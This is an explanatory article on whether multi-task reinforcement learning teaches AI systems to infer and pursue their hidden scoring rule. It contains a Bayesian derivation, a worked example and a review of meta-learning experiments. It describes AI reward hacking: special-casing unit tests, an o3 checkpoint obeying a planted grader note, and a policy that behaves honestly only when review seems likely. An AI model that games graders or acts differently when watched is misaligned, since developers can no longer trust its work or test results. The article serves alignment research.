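# Does training on many tasks teach AI systems to infer and pursue the score? The Bayes-optimality argument

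## The claim and the reinforcement learning behind it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, its behaviour receives a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. AI companies use this method heavily on language models, including those behind coding assistants. To train a coding assistant this way, developers prepare thousands of programming tasks and a way to score the result of each. The score may come from unit tests (short programs that check whether the code works), a second language model that rates how readable the code is, or the sum of the two. The assistant reads the request and the project's files and writes its code without ever seeing the scoring program.

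Developers hope that the assistant learns to write good code, but people who make the Bayes-optimality argument expect strong enough training on a collection like this to teach it to work out what earns points on each task and aim at that. The name refers to Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The best possible way to handle a task with an unknown scoring rule is to assign probabilities to the candidate rules, update them on any clues, and choose the action with the highest expected score.

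### Policies, graders and task distributions

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far. For the coding assistant, the policy is the trained network, and an action is the next piece of text it writes or the next command it runs. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the prompt to the final score, which is called the *reward*. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score (tests, a model, or a person), and the *scoring rule* is the function it applies.

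A scoring rule can differ from what its developers intended. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates outputs. Some of the tests contain errors. An agent that tries only to pass the correct tests gets less reward than one that also passes the erroneous tests and scores well with the reward model.

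The *task distribution* is the whole collection of training tasks together with how often each comes up. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, note that the tasks in such a distribution commonly share the same possible situations and actions, and differ only in the reward function, in how the environment responds and in the starting point. Write $p(i)$ for how often task $i$ comes up, $R_i$ for its scoring rule, $\tau$ for an episode and $\pi$ for the policy. In a simplified form of their notation, training tries to make this quantity large:

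$$J(\pi) = \sum_i p(i)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi,\, i)}\big[R_i(\tau)\big]$$

The formula gives the average score of one policy over all the tasks. The same $\pi$ is used for every $i$, so one network has to handle being graded by tests on one task and by a readability judge on another. The developers' intentions enter the formula only to the extent that the developers managed to write them into the $R_i$.

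A scoring rule is *hidden* when nobody tells the policy which $R_i$ applies. Hidden rules can still be easy to guess. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that coding tasks often contain clear cues about what the grader checks, with unit tests the clearest example. An odd formatting requirement or an error message also gives some information about what earns points.

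### Changing the weights and adapting within an episode

Two different processes can make the assistant better at a task, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

During training, the algorithm changes the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Each change is small and is based on scores from many episodes. After training ends, the weights stay fixed.

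The assistant can still adapt when its weights are frozen. For example, it can try a fix, read the error, notice that the project's tests check for a particular date format, and write the rest of its code to match. What it learned is stored only in the text of the current episode, so it is lost when the next one starts.

Beck and colleagues call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop. Their example is a robot cook that must work in someone's home, where the pots are in an unfamiliar cabinet. Training it from scratch in each new kitchen would take too long and might be dangerous. Developers could instead train it across many kitchens until it has learned how to adapt to a new one. This kind of training, which produces a system that adapts without further weight changes, is called *meta-learning*.

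Meta-learning can occur without anyone intending it. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists four conditions that let an agent acquire a learning procedure of its own: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with its past actions, memory that persists over time, and training on a distribution of tasks. The post argues that these are the default conditions of reinforcement learning, partly because even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks once the starting position varies. A modern coding assistant seems to meet all four. It sees error messages, its earlier commands remain in its context, the context works as memory, and it trains on thousands of tasks.

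In the textbook setting, as Beck and colleagues formulate it, the agent observes its reward after every step and often gets several episodes on the same task, so it can learn the scoring rule from the rewards it receives. A coding assistant usually gets its score only after its last action, so it has to infer the rule from cues alone. The mathematics covers both cases, but cues may reveal much less about the rule than a running score does, and how much they reveal varies from one training task to the next.

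### The argument in five steps

1. The training tasks have different scoring rules, and the system does not see them.
2. Training pushes the policy towards the highest expected score over the task distribution.
3. The policy with the highest expected score infers each task's scoring rule from the available evidence and acts on what it infers.
4. Stronger training (more of it, over more varied tasks, with more capable networks) brings the policy closer to that best policy.
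5. So strong training on many tasks yields *grader-seeking* systems, which condition their behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

Of the five steps, step 3, the claim about the best policy, is the theorem. Beck and colleagues treat the task's identity as something the agent cannot see, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. In that model the optimal policy depends on the history of observations, or on a summary of it such as the *belief state*, the probabilities an agent should assign to each possible scoring rule given what it has seen. A policy that is optimal in this model is called *Bayes-optimal*. The theorem specifies what the best policy does, but not how a network computes it. It also has less force when the cues carry no information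 or every candidate rule rewards the same action, because the best policy then gains nothing from inference.

Whether scoring rules vary, and whether stronger training approaches the optimum, are empirical questions, and the answers may differ between companies and between models. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers use few enough kinds of reward function for a patchwork of motives, perhaps one for each kind, to reach a near-maximal score. They also note that many current models probably finish training without finding cheats that would have raised their scores, and they do not expect even dangerously capable systems to behave in the maximally rewarded way. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found some evidence in the other direction: the tendency to side with the grader rose across checkpoints of one training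 run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Step 2, that training pushes towards a high expected score, is true by construction if it describes the objective. If it describes the result an algorithm reaches, it has been proved only under certain conditions. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of value iteration, which is guaranteed to converge but keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. No one could write out such a table for a language model.

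The conclusion, step 5, needs a conceptual move as well as the earlier premises, and most of the disagreement is probably about that move. Suppose the assistant comes to believe that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may take the grader's preference as evidence of what users want and write them for the users' sake. Both descriptions fit a policy that infers the scoring rule and acts on it, so deciding which is correct requires something beyond the theorem. Højmark and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in their own early experiments and had to redesign the measurement to account for it.

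### Who holds it and who resists it

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the meta-learning version of the argument in a reply to Turner, writing that a training algorithm that does not pursue reward can still produce a network that does. Conjecture's post claims that the conditions for this are ordinary, though its author concedes that an agent might learn heuristics that approximate the optimal behaviour without any planning.

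More recent work reaches a similar conclusion with less reliance on Bayes-optimality. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking, their term for grader-seeking, to grow with further training because tracking the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Mallen and Shlegeris describe how this might happen. A system has no tailored habit for an unfamiliar training task, but it may well know which actions would score well. Reinforcement then strengthens whatever general motive produced those actions. It strengthens a motive such as seeking reward on many tasks, but a narrow habit on only a few. They do not conclude that training must produce reward-seeking, since in their model three kinds of motivation earn the maximum reward: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming (seeking influence in deployment for the sake of some further goal), and a well-tuned combination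 of narrower drives.

Meinke (2026), in *Physics of RL*, turned the intuition about variety into a toy model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not, both routes can eventually reach a perfect score, and practice in one environment carries over to similar ones. Adding environments makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over if it starts out more skilled on average and transfers between environments at least as well as task-specific skill does. Those are substantial assumptions, and Meinke describes several parts of the model as unrealistic. He also grants that even infinitely long training need not produce reward-seeking, since a network could in the limiting case memorise a table of good actions for every environment.

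Turner is the best-known opponent of the claim. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, so an agent has no reason to pursue the reward signal unless training strengthened thoughts of pursuing it. He denies that reinforcement learning generally trains systems to optimise reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) objects more mildly that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several similar motives about as plausible, and that these carry different risks.

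### Reward hacking and grader-seeking

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Grader-seeking concerns what a system's behaviour depends on, and a system can show either one without the other.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a companion post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking. A model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" whenever it meets them. That is cheating, but it can be a reflex that involves no representation of a grader. In an older example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent had no notion of being graded. Conversely, a system that constantly reasons about its grader may do honest work throughout, because that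 is what its grader rewards.

The same post gives an example of grader-seeking in which the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. The researchers asked a late checkpoint from the o3 run for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray-looking block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

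Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a model having some internal picture of its grader, with its beliefs about what that grader rewards influencing its behavior. They say this can vary in degree and across settings. For example, a model may attend to graders in programming tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in ordinary chat. Their use of "grader" includes evaluation graders and deployment monitors, which is broader than most earlier usage. Their definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

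The objective above adds up scores one episode at a time, so the Bayes-optimality argument shows only that the best policy pursues the score of the current episode. The LessWrong essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes this on-episode kind from a system that wants reward for a larger "self", such as every model that shares its weights. Further premises are needed to conclude that training produces the second kind.

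### Why the answer matters

When their work is graded, a well-meaning assistant and a grader-seeking one can write identical code and get identical scores. Training uses only the scores, so in these cases it does not favor either assistant.

This makes grader-seeking harder to correct than most wrong lessons. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run right. Developers can fix that by moving the coin around during training. Højmark and colleagues argue that grader-seeking may have no equivalent fix, because a competent grader-seeker will pursue the reward wherever developers put it. Penalising misbehaviour may likewise teach the system only that this grader checks for the behaviour it penalised. Alignment tests also become less useful, since a grader-seeker that recognises a test has an incentive to pass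 it.

The two assistants can behave differently when the grader is mistaken, as with the erroneous tests, and when there is no grader. It is uncertain how a grader-seeker would behave without a grader. Højmark and colleagues expect problems, because nothing would then tie its behaviour to what the developers want. Meinke allows that it might behave well if it falls back on asking what a good grader would reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think such systems would probably keep acting much as they did in training. They consider these systems easier to control than schemers, but do not consider them safe.

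They also describe one way to catch a grader-seeker that pursues reward on the present episode. Developers can make a credible offer of high reward for something harmful or useless and see whether the system takes it. A pure reward-seeker should accept even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. A system that cares about reaching deployment should decline, and so should a well-meaning one.

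## Why the best policy over many tasks infers the hidden scoring rule

For a task with a single answer, a few lines of algebra prove the third step of the argument. The assistant receives a prompt $x$ (the request and the project's files) and gives one answer $a$. A scoring rule $R$ that the assistant never sees turns the answer into a score, $R(x,a)$. Across the task distribution, each combination of prompt and rule comes up with some frequency $p(x,R)$. If the policy gives answer $a$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, its average score is

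$$J(\pi)=\sum_{x}\sum_{R} p(x,R)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,R(x,a)$$

The frequency $p(x,R)$ is the product of $p(x)$, how often the prompt comes up, and $p(R\mid x)$, the share of rule $R$ among the tasks with that prompt. Collecting the terms for each prompt gives

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big[\sum_R p(R\mid x)\,R(x,a)\Big]$$

The bracket is the average score of answer $a$ over all the tasks with prompt $x$. A policy can choose its answer to each prompt independently of its answers to the others, so it gets the highest total by picking, for every prompt, an answer with the largest bracket:

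$$a^*(x)=\arg\max_a \sum_R p(R\mid x)\,R(x,a)$$

*Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (2018) uses the same expression for the expected reward of an agent that is unsure of its environment. The expression averages the reward over the possible environments, weighting each by its probability.

The shares $p(R\mid x)$ describe the training collection. Developers set them, knowingly or not, when they decide which tasks get unit tests and which get a reviewer. A policy that reaches the maximum has to act as though it knew the shares, at least for prompts where they affect the best answer.

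### An assistant with two possible scorers

Suppose, for illustration, that unit tests score 80% of coding tasks and a careful reviewer scores the other 20%. The assistant can do honest work, meaning it tries to solve the general problem, or it can *special-case* the tests by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Special-casing gets full marks on the tests and nothing from the reviewer. Honest work does well with the reviewer but gets only half marks on the tests, perhaps because some of them contain errors.

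| | Score under tests (80% of tasks) | Score under review (20% of tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Special-casing | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

If the prompt gives no hint about the scorer, special-casing wins by 0.80 to 0.58.

Now suppose the project's files include a style guide in 90% of the reviewed tasks and 20% of the tested ones. Out of 100 tasks, 20 go to the reviewer, and 18 of these have a style guide. The other 80 go to the tests, and 16 of these have one. So 34 tasks have a style guide, and the reviewer scores 18 of them, or 53%. In these tasks, honest work now averages 0.71 and special-casing averages 0.47. The tests score 64 of the 66 tasks with no style guide, and there special-casing averages 0.97 and honest work averages 0.51.

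The best policy therefore does the task honestly when it sees a style guide and special-cases the tests otherwise. Its average score is 0.882, against 0.80 for the best policy that ignores the style guide. A simple if-then rule gets the same 0.882 without using probabilities, so the average score alone cannot show whether a system has the score as a goal.

Inference makes the policy cheat less in this example. The policy that ignores the style guide special-cases all 100 tasks, while the policy that reads it does honest work on 34 of them. However, the second policy's honesty depends on signs that someone will review the code carefully. People who expect grader-seeking worry about this pattern, because honest behaviour on reviewed tasks is then poor evidence of how the policy behaves on the rest.

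An assistant that knew the scorer for certain would average 0.98, since it would special-case every tested task and work honestly on every reviewed one. An assistant that already reads the style guide averages 0.098 less, so that is the most it could gain per task by finding out the scorer. Most of the gap comes from the 16 tested tasks that have a style guide, where it loses half a point each by working honestly. The rest comes from the 2 reviewed tasks without one, where it special-cases and scores 0 instead of 0.9.

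Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) note in *VariBAD* that, in general, the best policy for an unknown task can never outperform the best policy for the same task when it is known. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) gives a case where the two perform equally well because the agent's initial probabilities rule out every task except the true one.

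### When inference gains nothing

Small changes to the example remove the advantage of reading the cue. If the style guide appears in half of the tasks under both scorers, the chance of review is still 0.2 after the assistant sees the guide. The best policy then acts on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and special-cases every task, which gives an average score of 0.80.

A cue can also carry information about the scoring rule without changing the best policy. Honest work has the higher expected score only when the chance of review exceeds about 0.36. Suppose the style guide appears in 60% of reviewed tasks and 30% of tested ones. Seeing it raises the chance of review from 0.2 to 0.33, which is still below 0.36, so the best policy special-cases with or without the guide. A network would not score higher by learning to track this cue.

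In the third change, honest work always passes the tests, so it scores 1 under tests and 0.9 under review. It ties with special-casing under tests and beats it under review, so the best policy does honest work everywhere and averages 0.98. Knowing the scorer would not raise that average. Developers aim for this when they repair faulty tests, and here the repair removes the benefit of both cheating and inferring the scorer. It does so only for the choice between these two actions. If the reviewer liked long comments and the tests ignored them, the policy would still have something to infer.

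Beck and colleagues state that an agent trained on many tasks does not have to identify the whole task, only the differences between tasks that change the optimal policy. In their example, an agent that has to reach a hidden goal does not need to know the position of an irrelevant object in the same space. Similarly, inferring a hidden scoring rule helps only when the scorers disagree about the best action and the cues separate the scorers well enough to change the agent's choice.

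The best policy also need not optimize for a single scorer. Suppose the assistant has a third option, honest code with a special case added for the tests it would otherwise fail, which scores 0.9 under tests and 0.6 under review. This option isn't the best under either scorer, but when the style guide is present, its expected score is 0.74, compared with 0.71 for honest work. An assistant that wrote only for the most likely scorer would not choose it. In the theorem, inferring the score means weighing every candidate rule, so a Bayes-optimal assistant may choose a compromise that isn't the best action under any single rule.

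### Updating beliefs over many steps

Coding assistants usually take many actions per task, and what they see along the way can change the probabilities. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the theory for this case to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, which others soon extended to problems with many states and unknown rewards. A 1967 book by Martin summarised the work of that period. Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*, covers methods for computing the best policies.

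A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of acting in steps. At each step the agent acts, and its action and the environment's current state together determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, describe training on many tasks as a process of this kind in which the task $w$ is hidden. The task is drawn with probability $p(w)$ at the start and stays the same until the end. The agent sees the ordinary state $x_t$ at each step $t$ but never sees $w$, which determines the rewards and how the environment responds.

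Write $b_t(w)$ for the probability that the belief state gives to task $w$ at step $t$. After the agent takes action $a_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and reaches the next state $x_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(w)=\frac{P_w(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\;b_t(w)}{\sum_{w'}P_{w'}(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\;b_t(w')}$$

Here $P_w(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$ is the probability of the new reward and state if the task is $w$. The update shifts probability from tasks that made the observation unlikely to tasks that made it likely. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

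The policy does not appear in the formula. Humplik and colleagues show that the probability that the agent would choose $a_t$ multiplies every term, but it is the same for every task because the agent does not know which task it is in, so it cancels. The agent's beliefs should therefore depend on what it did and what happened next, not on why it acted.

The update is easiest to follow in odds. Before the assistant reads anything, the odds of review against tests are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A style guide is 4.5 times as common in reviewed tasks, so finding one raises the odds to 1.125, equivalent to the earlier probability of 0.53. Suppose the assistant then finds a reviewer's comments about formatting in the project's change history, and that such comments appear in 60% of reviewed tasks and 10% of tested ones, independently of the style guide. The odds rise sixfold to 6.75, a probability of 0.87.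 Finding the comments first would give the same result.

### Why the belief state is enough

When the task is hidden, the current state and the agent's belief about the task can replace the full history of what the agent has seen and done, for three reasons.

1. The expected reward for an action is the average of its rewards under each task, weighted by the current belief.
2. The same weighting gives the probability of each possible next state.
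3. The update formula computes the next belief from the current belief and the newest observation, with no reference to anything earlier.

So if two histories end in the same state with the same belief, every plan from that point on has the same prospects after both, and a policy can't gain by treating them differently. Humplik and colleagues conclude that one can restrict the search for the best policy to policies of the form $\pi(a_t\mid x_t,b_t)$. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) explains this using the Markov property. The best policy depends on the past if the state alone describes the situation, but not once the description includes the belief.

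For a coding assistant, the state has to include the code written so far, because the grader will score it. The state can leave out how the assistant came to believe that a reviewer is likely.

Adding the belief to the state produces a new decision process, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which nothing relevant is hidden. A Bayes-optimal policy is an ordinary optimal policy for this process. Zintgraf and colleagues define its reward as the expected reward under the current belief. Each observation changes the belief in a predictable way, so planning in this process includes planning for what the agent will learn. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) use the full history instead of the belief, which gives the same optimal behaviour but takes more space. They also adopt Duff's view that a complete learning algorithm, including its trial and error, is a single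 policy in the enlarged process. The best policy is then the best learning algorithm for that collection of tasks.

One environment Humplik and colleagues built shows how a belief compresses a history. A rolling robot has to visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a secret order. The sequence has at most four tiles, each next to the one before, which leaves 704 possibilities. The robot gets a point each time it completes a longer stretch of the sequence than before, and a wrong tile resets its progress. To act well, it has to remember the longest stretch that has worked and the extensions that have failed. Once it knows the first two tiles, only neighbours of the second remain candidates for the third. It can forget the order of its failed attempts and the route it took between tiles. During training, the robot also saw a random part of the secret sequence at the start of each episode, much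 as a coding prompt reveals part of how the work will be scored.

The same work gives a reason to think that networks can learn such beliefs from examples. Humplik and colleagues gave their agents a separate network that predicted the hidden task from the history and was penalized more the less probability it gave the right answer. Computing the exact belief is usually infeasible, but whoever runs the training knows which task the system drew, and that task is an exact random sample from the distribution the belief should match. A flexible enough predictor trained on many such samples therefore comes close to the true belief. In a navigation task with a target hidden on a semicircle, an agent with such a predictor searched optimally, without going back over stretches it had already covered. The extra network helps with training, but the theory also allows a policy that goes directly from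 history to action, as Beck and colleagues point out. Such a policy can match the best score without computing a belief as an intermediate step.

### Inference without a visible score

The belief update above uses the reward $r_t$, but a coding assistant usually sees no score until its last action is over. This changes less than one might expect. Humplik and colleagues remark that letting the agent learn from its past rewards goes beyond the usual assumptions for decision problems with hidden states. In those problems, the agent learns from observations alone. To cover the coding assistant, one drops the reward from the update:

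$$b_{t+1}(w)\;\propto\;P_w(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\;b_t(w)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means one rescales the results to add up to 1. The three facts that make the belief sufficient still hold, because the episode's total score is the sum of the scores at each step, and an unseen score from an earlier step does not change the scores available at later steps.

Learning can also begin before the first action. In the derivation by Humplik and colleagues, the initial belief contains a factor for the first observation:

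$$b_0(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\;p_0(x_0\mid w)$$

The term $p_0(x_0\mid w)$ is the probability of starting in state $x_0$ if the task is $w$. For the robot, $x_0$ is its starting position. For a language model, $x_0$ is the prompt, and the style guide affects the belief through this term. If different scoring rules come with different kinds of prompt, the prompt is evidence about the rule even if nobody wrote it as a hint.

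If the files and commands respond in the same way whatever the scoring rule, the assistant's belief stays at $b_0$ for the whole episode, and the formula for a single answer also applies to the long task. If the prompt names the scorer, the assistant is certain of the scoring rule from the start. Beck and colleagues use the term multi-task reinforcement learning for the setting where the agent has a true description of its task, and they treat it as the easier version of the problem. Real coding tasks lie between these extremes. A failing test whose message includes the expected output narrows down what the tests check, while a request for "clean code" changes the probabilities only a little. If every training prompt is that vague about its grader, the Bayes-optimal policy hardly adapts.

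### Paying to find out

An assistant can also act to learn about the scorer. Suppose it can open a configuration file that identifies the scorer, but doing so lowers its score by 0.05 because training penalises long episodes. When there is a style guide, knowing the scorer raises the expected score from 0.71 to 0.95, a gain much larger than the penalty. When there is no style guide, the scorer is almost certainly tests, so confirming it adds less than 0.03, which is smaller than the penalty. The best policy therefore opens the file only when it has seen a style guide. It averages 0.945, compared with 0.93 for a policy that always opens the file and 0.882 for one that never does.

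Zintgraf and colleagues describe this as characteristic of a Bayes-optimal policy, which reduces its uncertainty only as far as doing so increases the return within the time available. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate it with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a certain reward of 21, or give up 5 to crawl to a nearby bush that has a one-in-ten chance of having better food. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future meals, it should visit the bush, because it can stay if it finds better food and otherwise go back to the weed permanently. If it cares mostly about the next meal, it should stay on the weed, and it never learns what the bush has. Each choice is Bayes-optimal for the weight the caterpillar gives to future meals. So a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn which task it faces, and a system that doesn't investigate its grader could still be Bayes-optimal.

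A common shortcut in the same literature is *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one task at random according to its belief and acts as if that task were the real one. On the tasks with a style guide, it would special-case 47% of the time and do honest work 53% of the time, averaging about 0.60, while the best policy gets 0.71. The gap is larger when the agent needs to search. Zintgraf and colleagues calculate this for a small grid world where an agent must find a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal strategy sweeps the possible locations systematically, and from the second attempt onwards it does as well as an agent that knows the goal. An agent using posterior sampling walks to one guessed location at a time and needs six attempts. Acting on a guess about the task is inference in the everyday sense, but it does not achieve the optimal behavior the theorem describes.

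How much a policy should explore depends on when the score starts to count. Beck and colleagues note that if the first few attempts at a task don't count toward the score, the best policy always uses them to gather information. Similarly, a coding assistant whose score depends only on the final state of the files can read the whole project before writing any code without lowering its score. Length penalties and time limits favor less exploration.

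### The conditions of the theorem

The result is exact, but only for an idealised policy with enough memory and unlimited computation, trained on a fixed task distribution. It covers only situations that occur in training.

The task distribution has to stay the same because the probabilities in the formulas are the frequencies of tasks in it. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out that a Bayes-optimal policy is optimal for a task drawn at random from the given distribution, but need not be optimal for the task at hand. The policy that reads the style guide chooses the worse action in 18 tasks out of 100 and is still the best available. If the developers later send nine tasks in ten to the reviewer, the same policy scores 0.82 on average, while honest work on everything scores 0.86. Developers also change which policy is best when they repair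 a grader or add new tasks halfway through training, and the policy then has to adapt. Training also uses a finite sample of tasks, and the best policy for the sample can differ from the best policy for the distribution they came from.

A policy needs memory to hold its belief about the scoring rule. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* observes that a policy that reacts only to its current belief is equivalent to one with a memory of its observations. A network that sees the latest file but has lost the style guide from its context is back at 0.80. Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) warn in *RL^3* that Bayes-optimal beliefs may be difficult to form when the task distribution is broad and the network is not powerful enough to combine its experience correctly. Language models have long contexts and large networks, which help with memory and capacity, but they also train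 on an unusually broad mix of tasks.

The theorem also ignores how hard policies are to compute, since it maximises over all possible policies. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that adding beliefs makes the state space far larger, because a probability distribution over continuous quantities can take infinitely many numbers to describe. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* describes the general problem as intractable. Zintgraf and colleagues agree, because the agent usually lacks a suitable description of the possible tasks, updating the belief is often infeasible, and planning remains infeasible even with the right belief. They instead train a network to approximate the optimal policy, so that it does no planning when it acts. This makes good approximations possible in some settings but does not guarantee them in others.

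Penalties or limits on thinking can change which policy is best, as well as how hard it is to find. Using the style guide raises the average score per task by 0.082, from 0.80 to 0.882. If reading the guide and working out its implications lowers the score by more than this, through a penalty on long outputs or because it leaves less effort for the code, then the best policy under those limits ignores the guide.

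Finally, the theorem places no constraint on behaviour in situations that never occur in training. The formula for $J(\pi)$ weights each prompt by $p(x)$, so the answer to a prompt with zero weight has no effect on the average score. Two Bayes-optimal policies could both earn 0.882 in training and then behave differently on requests from real users that look nothing like the training tasks, with one still special-casing whatever tests it finds and the other doing honest work. Rare prompts are nearly as unconstrained, since behaving badly on one task in a million lowers the average score by at most a millionth of a point.

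A Bayes-optimal agent also cannot infer a scoring rule that never occurs in training, because it starts by giving that rule zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so the result stays at zero however strong the evidence is. Beck and colleagues report a similar problem in practice, with methods built around identifying the task failing on new tasks that they cannot represent in the terms they learned during training. A strictly Bayes-optimal grader-seeker would have beliefs only about graders like those it trained with.

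## What memory-equipped agents learned in early multi-task experiments

The theorem describes the best policy, but a training run may not find it. Researchers have tested this mostly in small games, where they can compute the best policy and compare a trained network with it.

Many of these games are *bandits*, named after slot machines. A player chooses among several levers, called arms, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. Each pull can earn a reward and shows the player more about that arm's probability. Bandits with the same number of arms differ only in these probabilities, so a network that plays new ones well has to infer a hidden scoring rule during play.

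### Learning with frozen weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) published nearly the same experiment in November 2016. Both groups used recurrent networks, which carry an internal state (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. At each step, Duan's group gave its network the current situation, the previous action, the reward for that action and a signal marking the end of an attempt. Wang's group gave its networks for bandit tasks the previous action, the previous reward and the number of the current pull.

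An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights to raise total reward over many randomly drawn tasks. The network's internal state reset at the start of each task, so the network could store what it learned about a task only in that state, much as a coding assistant can store it only in the text of the episode. Duan and colleagues preserved the state across several attempts at the same task and trained the network to maximize total reward across those attempts, so exploring in early attempts could increase reward in later ones.

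Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, drawing every payout probability at random between 0 and 1, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. They measured *regret*, the expected reward a player loses by not always pulling the best arm. The network had less regret than Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling applied to bandits, and less than UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has tried less often. It had more regret than a player using *Gittins indices*, a 1979 method that gives each arm a number and yields the Bayes-optimal choice when arms are independent and rewards are discounted. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run probably did worse.

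When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. In a bandit, rewards are the only evidence about the scoring rule, so the network could not infer the rule without them.

Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits for each combination. Four of their nine combinations show the pattern:

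| Pulls and arms | Random play | Thompson sampling | Gittins indices | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could slightly outscore Gittins indices in short games because the indices are exactly optimal only for infinite games with discounted rewards, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate them. In the hardest case, the network closed about 88% of the gap between random play and the Gittins score.

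To find out why it fell short there, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins player. The copy played as well as the original, so the network could represent a near-optimal strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to find. Results were similar on larger problems, which were randomly generated decision processes with ten states and five actions. The network trained by reinforcement learning beat every hand-designed method they tried when it had 50 or fewer attempts at each problem, but lost to the best of them when it had 75 or more. They suggest that the training problem gets harder as the number of attempts grows.

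### Exploiting what the tasks have in common

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so each pull revealed as much about one arm as about the other. A general-purpose bandit algorithm treats each arm separately and so doesn't use this relationship. Networks trained on these bandits did about as well as Gittins indices and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on bandits with independent arms because, as the theory predicts, they had learned regularities of their training distribution that did not hold there.

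In one of these comparisons, training probably stopped short of the optimum. The better arm was hard to identify when the two probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6. On these hard bandits, networks trained on easier ones did as well as networks trained directly on the hard ones, or marginally better. No network could outperform one that had reached the optimum for the hard bandits.

The clearest case of deliberate investigation came from a game with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout encoded which arm paid 5. On the first pull alone, the eleventh arm is a poor choice, because it pays 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for an arm chosen at random from the other ten. But a player that pulls it once and then uses the code collects 20.55 on average over the whole game, while a player that tries the other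 arms one by one until it finds the one that pays 5 collects about 11.

The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once to get information, then pulled the best arm four times. A coding assistant makes the same kind of choice when it spends time opening a configuration file to find out who will score its work. Nobody told the network that information has value, but it earned more reward in training when it gathered the information first.

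Other experiments made the hidden structure less obvious. In one, the better arm changed during the game, quickly in some games and slowly in others, and the network could infer the pace only from its rewards. It adjusted the weight it gave recent results to match, and had less regret than the best learner with a fixed learning rate. Another was a two-stage game in which one first move usually led to the left room, the other usually led to the right room, and one room gave rewards far more often. If a player chooses the move for the right room, lands in the left room by chance and gets a reward, the better response is to switch to the move that usually leads left. A player that simply repeats rewarded moves would not switch. The network did, although its training algorithm only reinforced rewarded actions and built no model of the game. Neuroscientists usually read this pattern as a sign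 of planning, though Wang and colleagues note that other explanations fit it.

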